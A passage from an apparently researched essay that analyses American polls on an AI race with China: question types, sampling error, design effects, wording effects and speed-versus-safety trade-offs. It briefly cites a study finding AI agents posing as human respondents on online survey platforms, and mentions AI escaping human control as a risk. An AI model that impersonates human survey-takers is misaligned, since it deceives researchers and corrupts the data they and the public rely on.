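# Public and expert attitudes to an AI race with China, and the effects of calling it a race

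## What a poll about an AI race measures

American politicians and technology companies often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China. President Trump has called it "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", as Pew Research Center noted in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between nations that one side wins and the other loses. This framing usually comes with a policy conclusion. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Tom Swartz of the polling firm Change Research writes that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have all argued that regulation could make the country lose its technological lead.

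The strong form of the race claim starts from the idea that a lead in AI could last. Advanced AI would bring military, economic and scientific power, and might also speed up the development of better AI, so that a small lead grows into a large one. The first country to develop such AI could keep its advantage for decades, perhaps permanently. If that country is China, its government sets the terms for everyone else, and the United States may never get a second chance. On this view, China would continue even if America stopped, so slowing down would not make the dangerous system less likely to exist, and a worse government would control it.

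The opposing claim also assumes that AI may become very powerful, but nobody can yet guarantee that such systems will stay under human control. Developers who fear losing a race have a reason to cut testing and security, because both take time. Rushing raises the risk for both countries, including the one that wins, because an AI that escapes control or helps someone make a bioweapon would harm people in both, whoever built it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes how competition pushes firms and states to put speed and market share ahead of caution, and how governments may weaken safeguards to attract investment.

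### Four kinds of question

A poll can record what people believe and want, but it can't settle which claim is right, because both depend on facts about technology and about China that few respondents are in a position to know. Pollsters have asked about four separate things on AI and China.

Some poll questions are about which country is ahead. In June 2026 Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI, and 36% said China and 12% said the United States. These answers measure perceptions, and a person who thinks China is ahead may be alarmed or may not care.

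A leadership question measures how important people think it is for their own country to lead in AI, without mentioning any trade-off. Pew found that 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead. In a 2025 Gallup survey, described by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 79% called it important that the country have more advanced AI than others. Adding the 34% in Pew's survey who chose "somewhat important" brings Pew's total to 77%, close to Gallup's figure. The percentage in a headline can therefore differ by more than thirty points depending on which answers the writer counts as "important".

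A trade-off question asks respondents to give up some speed or lead for safety, or the reverse. Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. What respondents must give up for safety varies from poll to poll, and someone who accepts slower progress may still not want China to lead. Gallup's respondents had to accept only slower development, while Swartz and colleagues at Change Research asked voters to accept the possible loss of America's lead to China. In May 2024 the research consultancy Public First asked people to choose between staying at the technological frontier and responsible development "even if this meant other countries like China taking the lead". Forty-three percent chose the frontier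 and 35% chose responsible development.

Pollsters also ask about cooperation, and it matters which partners they mean. In Gallup's survey, 42% wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of its closest allies, and 14% alone. None of the options included working with China. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that advocates AI regulation, asked about shared safety standards with "other countries". The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording and shows that respondents first read an argument for coordinating with allies and an argument that China would carry on without restrictions. Because the question referred only to "other countries", a respondent could support the proposal while thinking only of allies such as Britain and Japan.

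### Wanting to lead and wanting to slow down

In the Gallup survey, 79% wanted the United States to have the more advanced AI and 80% wanted rules even if they slowed development. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59% of respondents (79 + 80 − 100) must have wanted both. In the RAND survey of 2,000 adults, 72% rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10 and 78% rated monitoring the most capable systems that highly, so at least half rated both at 6 or higher.

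These people's answers are consistent, because a leadership question doesn't mention what the lead would require giving up, and most people want many things that they would trade away for something else. Pew Research Center's guide to writing questions gives a well-known example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. Support fell to 43% when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Some people supported the war, but not at the risk of that many casualties. Swartz reads the AI polls the same way, as showing that voters value both the lead and safety, and that most choose safety when they have to pick.

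People can also want the United States both to lead and to slow down without contradicting themselves, unless they believe that slowing down means falling behind. The United States could slow down and still lead if China were far enough behind or slowed down too. The third of Americans who think China is already ahead don't see an American lead to give up.

### Who answers

A probability panel, such as Pew's American Trends Panel, is a group of regular survey-takers recruited at random, usually from a postal list of home addresses. Because the polling organisation knows each address's chance of selection, it can calculate sampling error. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who often join through online advertisements or websites that pay for answers. The pollster then weights their answers to make the group resemble the population.

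Weighting counts some people's answers more than others'. If young men make up 10% of voters but only 5% of a sample, each young man's answers count double. The AI Policy Institute weighted its June 2026 poll by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, as it explains in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Weighting corrects a sample only for the traits it uses. If people who volunteer for online surveys are more at ease with technology than other people of the same age, education and politics, the weights do not correct for that difference.

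Pew has measured how much sampling method affects the accuracy of polls in general. In 2021 it put the same questions to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, with about 5,000 people in each, and compared the answers with 28 figures from government data (*Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*). The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was about 11 points. The probability panels also had a bias: all three overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because people who agree to join panels are more civic-minded than average.

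Pew traced much of the opt-in error to "bogus respondents" who answer yes to nearly everything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of people said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, against 1% to 2% in the probability panels. AI agents that fill in surveys now add to the problem. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested respondents on seven platforms for signs of such agents. Between 6% and 41% failed at least one test, compared with 2.4% of people the researchers watched in person. The failure rate was 11.8% among 76 respondents on a product of Cint, the firm whose exchange also supplied the AI Policy Institute's respondents. The institute used a different Cint product, the sample was small, and some of the failures may have been humans pasting in text, so the figure is more a reason for caution than an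 estimate of fraud in the institute's poll. Opt-in panels are more exposed because an AI can volunteer for them, whereas researchers pick the households they invite to probability panels (*Public opinion trends in American society*, 2026).

The institute defends its method with a check from 2023, when it had the pollster YouGov repeat some of its questions and got similar results. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the check only compares one volunteer panel with another.

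### Sampling error: a worked example

For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters quote that value. With the AI Policy Institute's 1,007 respondents it comes to 0.0309, or about 3.1 percentage points. If a pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in every 100 would land within 3.1 points of the true figure.

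The institute reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, compared with 3.09 for a simple random sample of 1,007 people. The likely reason is weighting. When some people's answers count double and others count half, chance affects the result more. The design effect measures this as the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so the implied design effect is (4.2 / 3.09)², or about 1.85. Dividing 1,007 by 1.85 gives an effective sample of about 545, which means the poll is roughly as precise as a simple random sample of that size.

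The same arithmetic works for other polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania publishes its design effect, from which the formula gives a margin of 3.49 points, close to the 3.48 the centre reports. The other rows below come from *AI Principles* (2026), an online poll for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and from a probability-panel survey that Labow (2026) summarises in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

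| Poll (2026) | Respondents | Simple margin | Reported margin | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.85 | 545 |
| FLI, February | 1,004 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 2.31 | 435 |
| Labow (AP-NORC), September | 2,140 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.87 | 1,140 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 | 2.7 | 3.48 | 1.67 | 790 |

Not every pollster adjusts the margin of error for weighting. In May 2026, Fox News reported a margin of 3 points for a poll of 1,002 registered voters, which is what the simple formula gives without the adjustment. A poll may therefore report a smaller margin only because the pollster skipped this step.

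A more serious problem for opt-in polls is that the margin-of-error formula assumes random selection. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, allows pollsters with volunteer samples to report a measure of precision only if they describe in detail the statistical model behind it and how they checked the model's assumptions. The AI Policy Institute's methodology section lists the weighting variables but gives no such description. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk to AAPOR's annual conference, Langer (2026) quoted earlier AAPOR guidance that calls such margins of error misleading.

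Even a valid margin of error covers only sampling error. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024) want pollsters to publish a "total margin of error" that includes other sources of error. Pew's comparison suggests how large those can be. The simple margin for 5,000 respondents is 1.4 points, but the opt-in samples missed by 5.8 on average, and a larger sample would have missed by about as much. An error of that size could erase the gap in Public First's 43% to 35% result, but not in Gallup's 80% to 9%.

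### How the form of a question moves the answer

In a forced-choice question, respondents pick the position closest to their own from two or more options. This keeps people from endorsing every position, but the result depends on which alternatives are offered. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a ban on local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the other option changed from unregulated data centers to regulated ones.

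Pollsters also differ in whether they let people say they are not sure. When Pew asked who is ahead in AI, a third of respondents chose that answer. If Pew had left them out, the share naming China would have risen from 36% to 55%, a majority. The Annenberg Public Policy Center keeps undecided people in its percentages, which is the safer practice on a subject that many people have hardly considered.

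Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* examines this bias in research on conspiracy theories, which often asks people whether they agree with a claim. Polls about AI have the same problem. The AI Policy Institute's three agree-or-disagree items drew 82% to 86% agreement, and none presented a counterargument. One item combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it, so respondents who accepted only one had no good answer. Bogus respondents who habitually say yes inflate such figures further. Langer cites a 2026 finding by Pape and Price that respondents in probability panels are less often inattentive and less affected by question wording, so opt-in polls may exaggerate how easily the public changes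 its mind.

A sponsor can affect a poll in two ways. First, respondents may tailor their answers to what they guess the sponsor wants to hear. In *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error*, Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues told members of two opt-in panels different things about a survey's topic and sponsor. This barely changed who took part but seemed to shift some answers. Second, and probably more important here, the sponsor decides what to ask and what to publish. Brookings' *From Hootie to Harry and Louise* describes how well lobbyists and interest groups understand how to use polls to control a story. Both the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute want stricter rules for AI. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works to keep the United States ahead in technology, so the large majority in its survey who favored rules over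 speed is harder to attribute to the sponsor.

### What other kinds of evidence add

Catalist's *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (2021) reports a strong correlation between issue polls and the results of ballot initiatives, but popular positions tended to do worse at the ballot box than in the polls. Support for AI rules would probably shrink in the same way once a campaign began.

Testing whether talk of a race changes people's minds requires an experiment rather than a single poll. In a framing experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different arguments or wordings before answering the same question, so any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the text. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between policies whose features the researcher varies at random, which shows how much each feature affects their choices. Both measure the effect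 of a few sentences, usually within minutes, and years of speeches may affect people differently.

Surveys of AI researchers and national security professionals reach better-informed people. But there is no complete list of these experts to sample from, many of those invited never reply, and skill in machine learning does not help someone predict what Beijing will do. Theorists can work out the conditions under which a race makes both sides less safe, but a model cannot establish that those conditions hold between the United States and China. Policy documents are good evidence of what officials said and ordered, but much weaker evidence of whether the race argument influenced a decision or was used afterwards to justify it. Historians of the nuclear and space races can compare what leaders believed about their rival with what the rival was doing, which nobody can yet do for AI. But two cases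 are a small basis for generalising, and in neither were private companies selling the technology to the public as they built it.

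## Who people think is ahead, and whether they want to lead

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 36% of Americans said China was ahead in AI and 12% said the United States was. Another 18% said the two were about equally advanced, and 33% were not sure. Less than two weeks before the survey began, President Trump had said "We are leading China by a lot" (Dahlkamp 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*, Politico), but even among Republicans, only 17% said the United States was ahead.

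The table gives Pew's results in per cent. Each party includes people who lean towards it, and the last column comes from Pew's leadership question.

| Group | US ahead | About equal | China ahead | Not sure | Leading is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 12 | 18 | 36 | 33 | 43 |
| Men | 18 | 22 | 31 | 29 | 50 |
| Women | 7 | 14 | 41 | 37 | 36 |
| Republicans | 17 | 20 | 30 | 33 | 54 |
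| Democrats | 9 | 16 | 43 | 32 | 34 |

Among people who use AI chatbots, 28% were unsure which country is ahead, compared with 38% of people who don't. Users were more likely to name the United States (16% against 9%) or to call the countries equal (20% against 16%), but 36% of each group named China.

"More advanced" can mean several things. By the spring of 2026, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on standard tests had shrunk to a few percentage points, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. The news site Digital Today reported from the same index that the United States still led in capital, infrastructure and AI chips, while China led in patents, papers and autonomous robots. Respondents could therefore reasonably give Pew opposite answers depending on whether they were thinking of chips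 or robots.

Americans already had a modest view of their own country's AI in 2018. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a survey from that year that asked people to rate AI research in either the United States or China against that of other industrialised countries. Ten percent called American research the best in the world and 36% called it above average. For China the figures were 7% and 45%, so the combined share was slightly higher for China, at 52% against 46%. Each person rated only one country, so nobody compared the two directly. The low ratings may also have had little to do with AI, since the chapter cites a 2015 report in which 15% of the public called American science in general the best in the world, compared with 45% of scientists.

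In 2025, Gallup asked whether the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI, keeping pace or falling behind. Vigers and Lall report that 12% said it was moving ahead, 34% said it was keeping pace, 22% said it was falling behind and 32% were unsure. Someone who thinks America has a large but shrinking lead could reasonably answer "falling behind", so these figures don't show who people thought was in front. The share who were unsure is almost the same as in Pew's survey a year later.

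In a Gallup poll, 15% of respondents were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) contrasts this with a 1965 poll in which nearly half of Americans thought their country was ahead of Russia in space. The comparison is loose because the 1965 figure is about who was ahead at the time, not who would be ahead in the future.

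### A poll with the opposite result

A week before Pew began its survey, the press reported a poll by the consultancy Public First in which Americans gave nearly the reverse answer. Fifty-one percent said the United States was ahead and 24% said China was, according to Chen (2026), in *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*. The poll covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and respondents in most of those countries put China first. With about 1,200 people per country on average, the simple margin of error is about 3 points, so chance does not explain the 39-point difference between the two polls' figures for the United States.

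Part of the gap could come from the answer options. Pew offered both "about equally advanced" and "not sure", and 51% of its respondents chose one or the other, whereas only about 25% named neither country in Public First's poll. Suppose Pew had dropped an option and 26% of its sample had named the United States instead. The American share would have risen from 12% to 38%, well short of the 51% in Public First's poll. China's share would have stayed at 36%, because removing an option would give people no reason to stop choosing China, but in Public First's poll it was 24%. Among people who named a country, 75% chose China in Pew's survey and 32% did in Public First's.

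The pollsters may also have reached different people. Pew draws on a panel of randomly selected adults, as Park (2026) describes in *Methodology*. If Public First relied on volunteers, as many online pollsters do, its sample may have contained more people who are comfortable with technology. Pew's results suggest this would not matter much. Only 16% of chatbot users in its survey put the United States ahead, so even a sample of only chatbot users would fall far short of 51%. The same is true of a sample of men (18%) or of Republicans (17%). Careless respondents who click at random might add several points to the share who put the United States ahead, but hardly 39.

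By elimination, the wording of the questions is probably the main cause of the conflict. Dahlkamp describes Public First's question as being about the "dominant AI superpower", while Chen describes it as being about which country is ahead in "AI capability and innovation". Pew asked which country was more advanced in *developing* AI. A question about dominance may make people think of the size of American technology companies, or of American power generally, and a person can believe that those companies dominate the market while Chinese engineers are moving faster. A pollster could test the effect of wording cheaply by giving each version to a random half of one sample.

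A third of Pew's respondents were unsure, so many of the others probably hold their view loosely and could be swayed by wording. Neither poll is enough to say without qualification that Americans think they are winning or losing.

### Who wants the United States to lead

In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22% of respondents said it was extremely important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 21% very important, 34% somewhat important, 13% not too important and 9% not at all important. The question had no "not sure" option and almost nobody skipped it, so even people who didn't know which country was ahead rated how important it was to lead.

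Views differ most by age. The share who called leading extremely or very important was 26% among adults under 30, 37% among those aged 30 to 49, 51% among those aged 50 to 64, and 56% among those 65 and older. In the youngest group, a larger share (36%) called it not too or not at all important. The gap between the oldest and youngest groups is 30 points, compared with 20 between the parties, 14 between men and women, and 11 between people with and without a bachelor's degree.

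Young adults may be less keen for the US to lead in AI partly because they are more pessimistic about its effect on society. Among Americans aged 18 to 24 in Public First's polls, those who expected AI to improve society outnumbered those who expected it to make society worse by 4 points in 2025. A year later, the pessimists were ahead by 13 points, Dahlkamp reports. But this explanation comes from comparing separate polls, and young adults may simply care less about American leadership in any field.

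In Pew's figures for sex and party, the groups more likely to think China is ahead attach less importance to America leading. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to put China ahead, by 43% to 30%, and less likely to call leading extremely or very important, by 34% to 54%. Women differ from men in the same two ways. These are averages for large groups, and within each party the people who see China ahead may care more about catching up. But the averages suggest that believing in a Chinese lead is not enough by itself to make someone want to race. Party loyalty may affect both answers, since Republicans have heard a president of their own party say that the country must lead and already does.

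The highest figures came from Gallup's 2025 survey, an online poll of 3,128 adults (Uchida, 2025, *Key takeaways on Americans' use and knowledge of and trust in AI*). Eighty-five percent agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was under way, and 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Agreeing that countries compete is weaker than accepting the race framing, since companies and countries often compete without anyone winning for good.

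Gallup repeated the survey in June 2026 with 3,152 adults. The highlights in its *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) cover use, knowledge, trust and training, but include no new figure on leadership. In the survey, 68% of adults called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier.

Some of the wish to lead looks defensive. In the 2025 survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). On whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons that use AI, 39% were in favour and 48% against. When the question supposed that other countries had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. The people who account for this difference want America to keep up with its rivals but would rather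 it did not go first. Asking whether America should lead doesn't distinguish them from people who want it ahead regardless of what other countries do.

### Where to draw the line

In the spring of 2025 RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI development and use, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) gives the weighted number of people at each score, so readers can see how the headline depends on which scores count as "crucial".

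| Score | Share giving this score (%) | Share giving this score or higher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| 9 | 7.4 | 44.5 |
| 8 | 12.0 | 56.4 |
| 7 | 9.1 | 65.5 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 71.6 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 84.7 |
| 0 to 4 | 15.3 | 100 |

The share of Americans who think leading in AI is important depends on which scores are counted. RAND's headline figure of 72% includes everyone who gave a 6 or more. Counting only scores of 8 or more gives 56%, and counting only 10s gives 37%. The average score is 7.3 and the median is 8, so the typical respondent does lean clearly towards leading. But a 6 is only one step above the midpoint, and someone who gives a 6 may feel much the same as the 13% who gave a 5.

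RAND set out to learn whether the public shares the government's view of AI as a "must-win" contest, and calls the answer a "resounding yes" based on a cut-off score of 6. That cut-off is lenient, because the only score RAND defined as critical to the national interest was 10. By that standard, a minority of the public (37%) sees AI as a contest America must win, though 10 was by far the most common score.

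This also explains how RAND's "resounding yes" and Pew's 43% can describe much the same public. If a 9 or 10 on RAND's scale corresponds to "extremely" or "very" important on Pew's, the two surveys found 44% and 43%. Lower down, Pew's 77% who called leading at least somewhat important falls between RAND's 72% at 6 or higher and its 85% at 5 or higher. The match is weaker at the very top, where 37% gave RAND a 10 but only 22% told Pew that leading was extremely important. Either some people who would give a 10 would choose "very important" on Pew's scale, or opinion cooled in the year between the surveys. The conversion between the scales is guesswork, because nobody has asked the same people both questions. Still, both surveys could be right even if the public didn't change its mind.

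The RAND and Pew surveys also both found that men considered leadership more important than women did, and that older people considered it more important than younger people did. People with no education beyond high school considered it less important. Because the surveys used different panels and scales, these patterns are more reliable than any single percentage.

### What familiarity with AI predicts

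RAND also asked people how familiar they were with AI applications such as ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and self-driving cars. After adjusting for sex, education and age, the researchers found that people who called themselves more familiar with AI gave American leadership higher ratings. Familiarity did not predict how concerned people would be if China became the world leader, a question on which 72% again gave a 6 or higher. Based on this contrast, RAND suggests that many Americans want to lead in order to seize the opportunities of a promising technology, and that their worry about China reflects a general sense of rivalry with that country rather than fears about AI.

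The first inference doesn't follow from the data. People who know AI well may see more opportunities in it, but they may also have heard more about AI weapons and cyberattacks, or more speeches about the race. RAND adjusted for three traits, but not for party or interest in politics. Someone who follows the news closely might be more familiar with AI and also care more about leading in it for that reason alone.

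The second inference assumes that familiarity has no effect on worry about China, but in RAND's graph that worry also rises slightly with familiarity. Showing that familiarity matters more for one attitude than for the other would require testing whether the two slopes differ, and RAND reports no such test. Even a flat line wouldn't settle the question, because someone who has never used ChatGPT can still fear what the Chinese government might do with advanced AI. A better check would be to ask how concerned people would be if China led the world in another technology, such as batteries. If they were just as concerned, RAND's reading would look much stronger.

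People's own explanations suggest that rivalry is a large part of why they want to lead, whereas RAND saw mainly opportunity. In *What does the public think about AI?* (2024), Dupont, Ali and colleagues asked Americans who had chosen between staying at the technological frontier and responsible development to explain their choice in a sentence or two. Those who chose the frontier tended to cite the danger of letting countries such as China get ahead. One man wrote that he did not want China "ahead in anything", which is the general rivalry that RAND describes. Another feared that China could use better AI to cripple American systems, which is a fear about AI in particular. A few wrote about the good that new products could do. This evidence is thin, because the published answers are a selection and the question itself had mentioned China, which no doubt put the country in people's minds.

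### Agreement on a goal with no price attached

Most Americans want their country to lead, which partly supports RAND's conclusion that public opinion and policy are "in sync", at least for now. But the policy RAND refers to, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. RAND did not ask about dominance, and a country can lead the world without being unchallenged.

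RAND also says the public appears to agree that winning the race "should be a top national priority", but respondents rated AI leadership on its own scale rather than ranking it against other priorities. They could have given a 10 to leadership and to everything else they were asked about. Slightly more people gave a 6 or higher to monitoring the most capable AI systems than to leading.

Other polls from that spring included questions about trade-offs. In March 2025 Swartz and colleagues surveyed 2,299 registered voters, and a majority wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow China's progress. A majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive globally, and this held across party lines. In Gallup's survey, most respondents wanted the United States to have the more advanced AI, but respondents also chose safety rules over speed by a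 wide margin.

More recent polling also suggests that the public is not eager to race. Sixty-four percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in October in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). The poll question did not mention China, and a person could want AI to slow down everywhere and still want the United States to lead.

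RAND's claim has more support when people are asked about losing the lead itself. In the 2024 poll by Dupont and colleagues, more people chose being at the frontier than responsible development once they were told that China might take the lead. Older, wealthier, better educated and more right-wing respondents were slightly more likely to choose the frontier, but about a third of these groups still chose responsible development. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a similar division in a Politico poll from September 2026. In that poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk.

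## Polls that make people choose between speed and safety

In most trade-off polls, a large majority of Americans put safety ahead of speed, so the division in Politico's poll is unusual. An Axios Harris poll in May 2025 found that 77% wanted companies to go slowly and get AI right, while 23% wanted them to go fast. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters chose careful over rapid development in a December 2025 Fox News poll. *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) describes a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% cared more about safe development than about keeping the United States ahead. The largest majority was in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, in which 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if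 these slowed development.

The questions differ in what respondents had to accept in return for safety. The table, which shortens the wording, starts with slower development and ends with other countries taking the lead.

| Poll | Respondents | Choice for safety | Choice for speed or the lead | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Americans | Go slowly and get AI right | Go fast | 77 to 23 |
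| Gallup, 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as fast as possible, even if that means fewer rules | 80 to 9 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Require independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Oppose the requirement | 86 to 9 |
| Balara (Fox News), December 2025 | 1,001 voters | Develop AI carefully, to manage risks to the United States | Develop AI rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 to 20 |
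| International Business Times (Reuters/Ipsos), September 2026 | US adults | Safe and responsible development matters more | Keeping the United States ahead of other countries matters more | 73 to 23 |
| Swartz (Change Research), April 2026 | 2,702 voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead may pass to China | No stricter rules | Majority for rules |
| Goddard (Politico), September 2026 | Americans | Acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Not acceptable | Split |
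| Dupont and colleagues (Public First), May 2024 | Americans | Responsible development, even if countries like China take the lead | Staying at the technological frontier | 35 to 43 |

About four in five respondents chose safety when it meant only slower development. When it meant losing America's lead, the results ranged from a majority for stricter rules to a plurality for staying at the frontier. This drop in support for safety is large and in the direction one would expect, but the polls also differ in date, sample and answer options, so the table can't show how much of it comes from the different trade-off.

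### What the safe choice costs

Slower development is no sacrifice for people who already think AI is moving too fast. Labow reports that 64% of adults thought so in late September 2026, in a probability-panel survey that ran on almost the same days as Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac's question was therefore a real trade-off only for the other 36%. Even if all of the 64% supported the standards, the other 22 points of the 86% support must have come from that 36%. So at least six in ten of the people who did not think AI was moving too fast (22/36) accepted rules that might slow it. The figure is rough because it combines two surveys, but it suggests that support for standards extends well beyond people who want a slowdown anyway.

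Gallup's question also made the choice easier for respondents because it asked about *maintaining* rules for safety and data security. Gallup notes that it did not explore which rules people had in mind. A respondent could have thought of ordinary privacy law and chosen the rules without wanting any new ones.

The Fox News question is the only one in the table that mentions China without attaching a drawback to caution. It gave managing risks as the reason for a careful approach and staying ahead of countries like China as the reason for a rapid one. Voters who believed that American companies could be careful and still stay ahead had no reason to choose speed. The 80% support for caution therefore shows that mentioning China isn't enough to make most people want to hurry, but it doesn't show that they would accept a Chinese lead.

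The 80% of voters who wanted careful development didn't necessarily want new laws either. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% of all the voters polled chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about 10% wanted no regulation. Roughly 38% would therefore leave oversight to the industry or to nobody, so at least 18% of voters (80 + 38 − 100) wanted careful development without government oversight.

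Reuters/Ipsos asked which goal was more important, developing AI safely and responsibly or keeping the United States ahead, and 73% chose safety. Respondents had to rank the two goals, but they did not have to give either one up. Many of the 73% may expect to get both, and may answer differently if safety meant losing the lead. Almost nobody opposes developing AI safely and responsibly, so that option was attractive whatever the alternative.

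Most voters in the Change Research poll preferred stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead to China as a result. Of all the results in the table, this is the most direct evidence against the claim that Americans would rather race than regulate. However, Swartz reports only "a majority", without percentages, which could mean anything from 51% to the 80% that Gallup found when it asked people to give up much less.

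### Why Politico's respondents were split

Timing doesn't explain why Politico found opinion divided when other pollsters found large majorities. Politico published its poll on 16 September 2026. In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, respondents favored safety by 73% to 23% (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

The main difference is probably that Politico's question mentioned a downside to choosing safety. It asked whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind in order to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. A person can rank safety above leadership, as most people did in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and still refuse to fall behind. Quinnipiac's results suggest that many Americans would find such a question difficult. Besides the 86% who supported safety standards, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was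 important, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). At least 55% (86 + 69 − 100) must have held both views. As the article points out, it is unclear which of the two matters more to them, and they could choose either one when a pollster makes them pick.

How likely the loss seems should matter too. A respondent who thinks of slowing down as a gamble would accept it if

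S > p × L

where S is the value of the added safety, L is the harm of losing the lead, and p is the probability that slowing down causes that loss. Suppose someone thinks losing the lead would be four times as bad as the added safety is good. That person accepts a slowdown as long as the chance of losing the lead is below 25%. Gallup and Quinnipiac left p entirely to the respondent's imagination, and many people probably never thought of it. Dupont and colleagues set it to 1 by asking about responsible development even if it *meant* China taking the lead, and they found the least support for the safe choice. Few people calculate like this when they fill in a survey, but the model shows why two polls that both mention China can get different answers from the same person.

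Politico's "potentially" falls between these cases, and so does Change Research's wording. Change Research found a majority for the safe side, so uncertainty about the loss can't explain why the two polls differ. One possible reason is that Change Research offered stricter rules, while Politico asked about slowing down. People may like rules for reasons unrelated to speed, such as protecting their data or their jobs. The results could also be closer than they sound. Change Research's 52% majority for the safe side is only four points above the 48% in Politico's poll, where 45% chose the other side.

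Accepting "don't know" as an answer can also leave both sides short of a majority. When Fox News instead asks voters to pick one of two positions, the answers add up to nearly 100%, and one side usually wins more than half.

In Politico's poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, yet many rejected a slowdown. If half of them rejected it, at least 13% of the sample did so despite believing that the danger was real. These views are compatible, because a real possibility need not be a high risk. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 33% of respondents to an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post said the growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty could call it a real possibility and still consider Chinese dominance the more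 urgent danger.

Respondents may also doubt that slowing down would reduce the risk, even though Politico's question assumed it would. If the strong race claim is right and China would carry on regardless, even people who are frightened of AI have a reason to oppose slowing down.

Trump voters contributed to the split. Goddard quotes Politico as saying that they were particularly likely to prioritize keeping a lead. The public as a whole can be evenly split even when a solid majority of everyone else accepts slowing down. To use invented figures, if 30% of respondents voted for Trump and 25% of them accepted slowing down, compared with 60% of everyone else, the total would be 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 60, or 49.5%.

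### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked about the pace of AI within a few weeks of one another, so changes in the news explain less of the variation than usual. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Together that makes 77%, compared with the 64% in the AP-NORC survey who thought AI was developing too fast. The margin of error for a difference between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of the squared margins:

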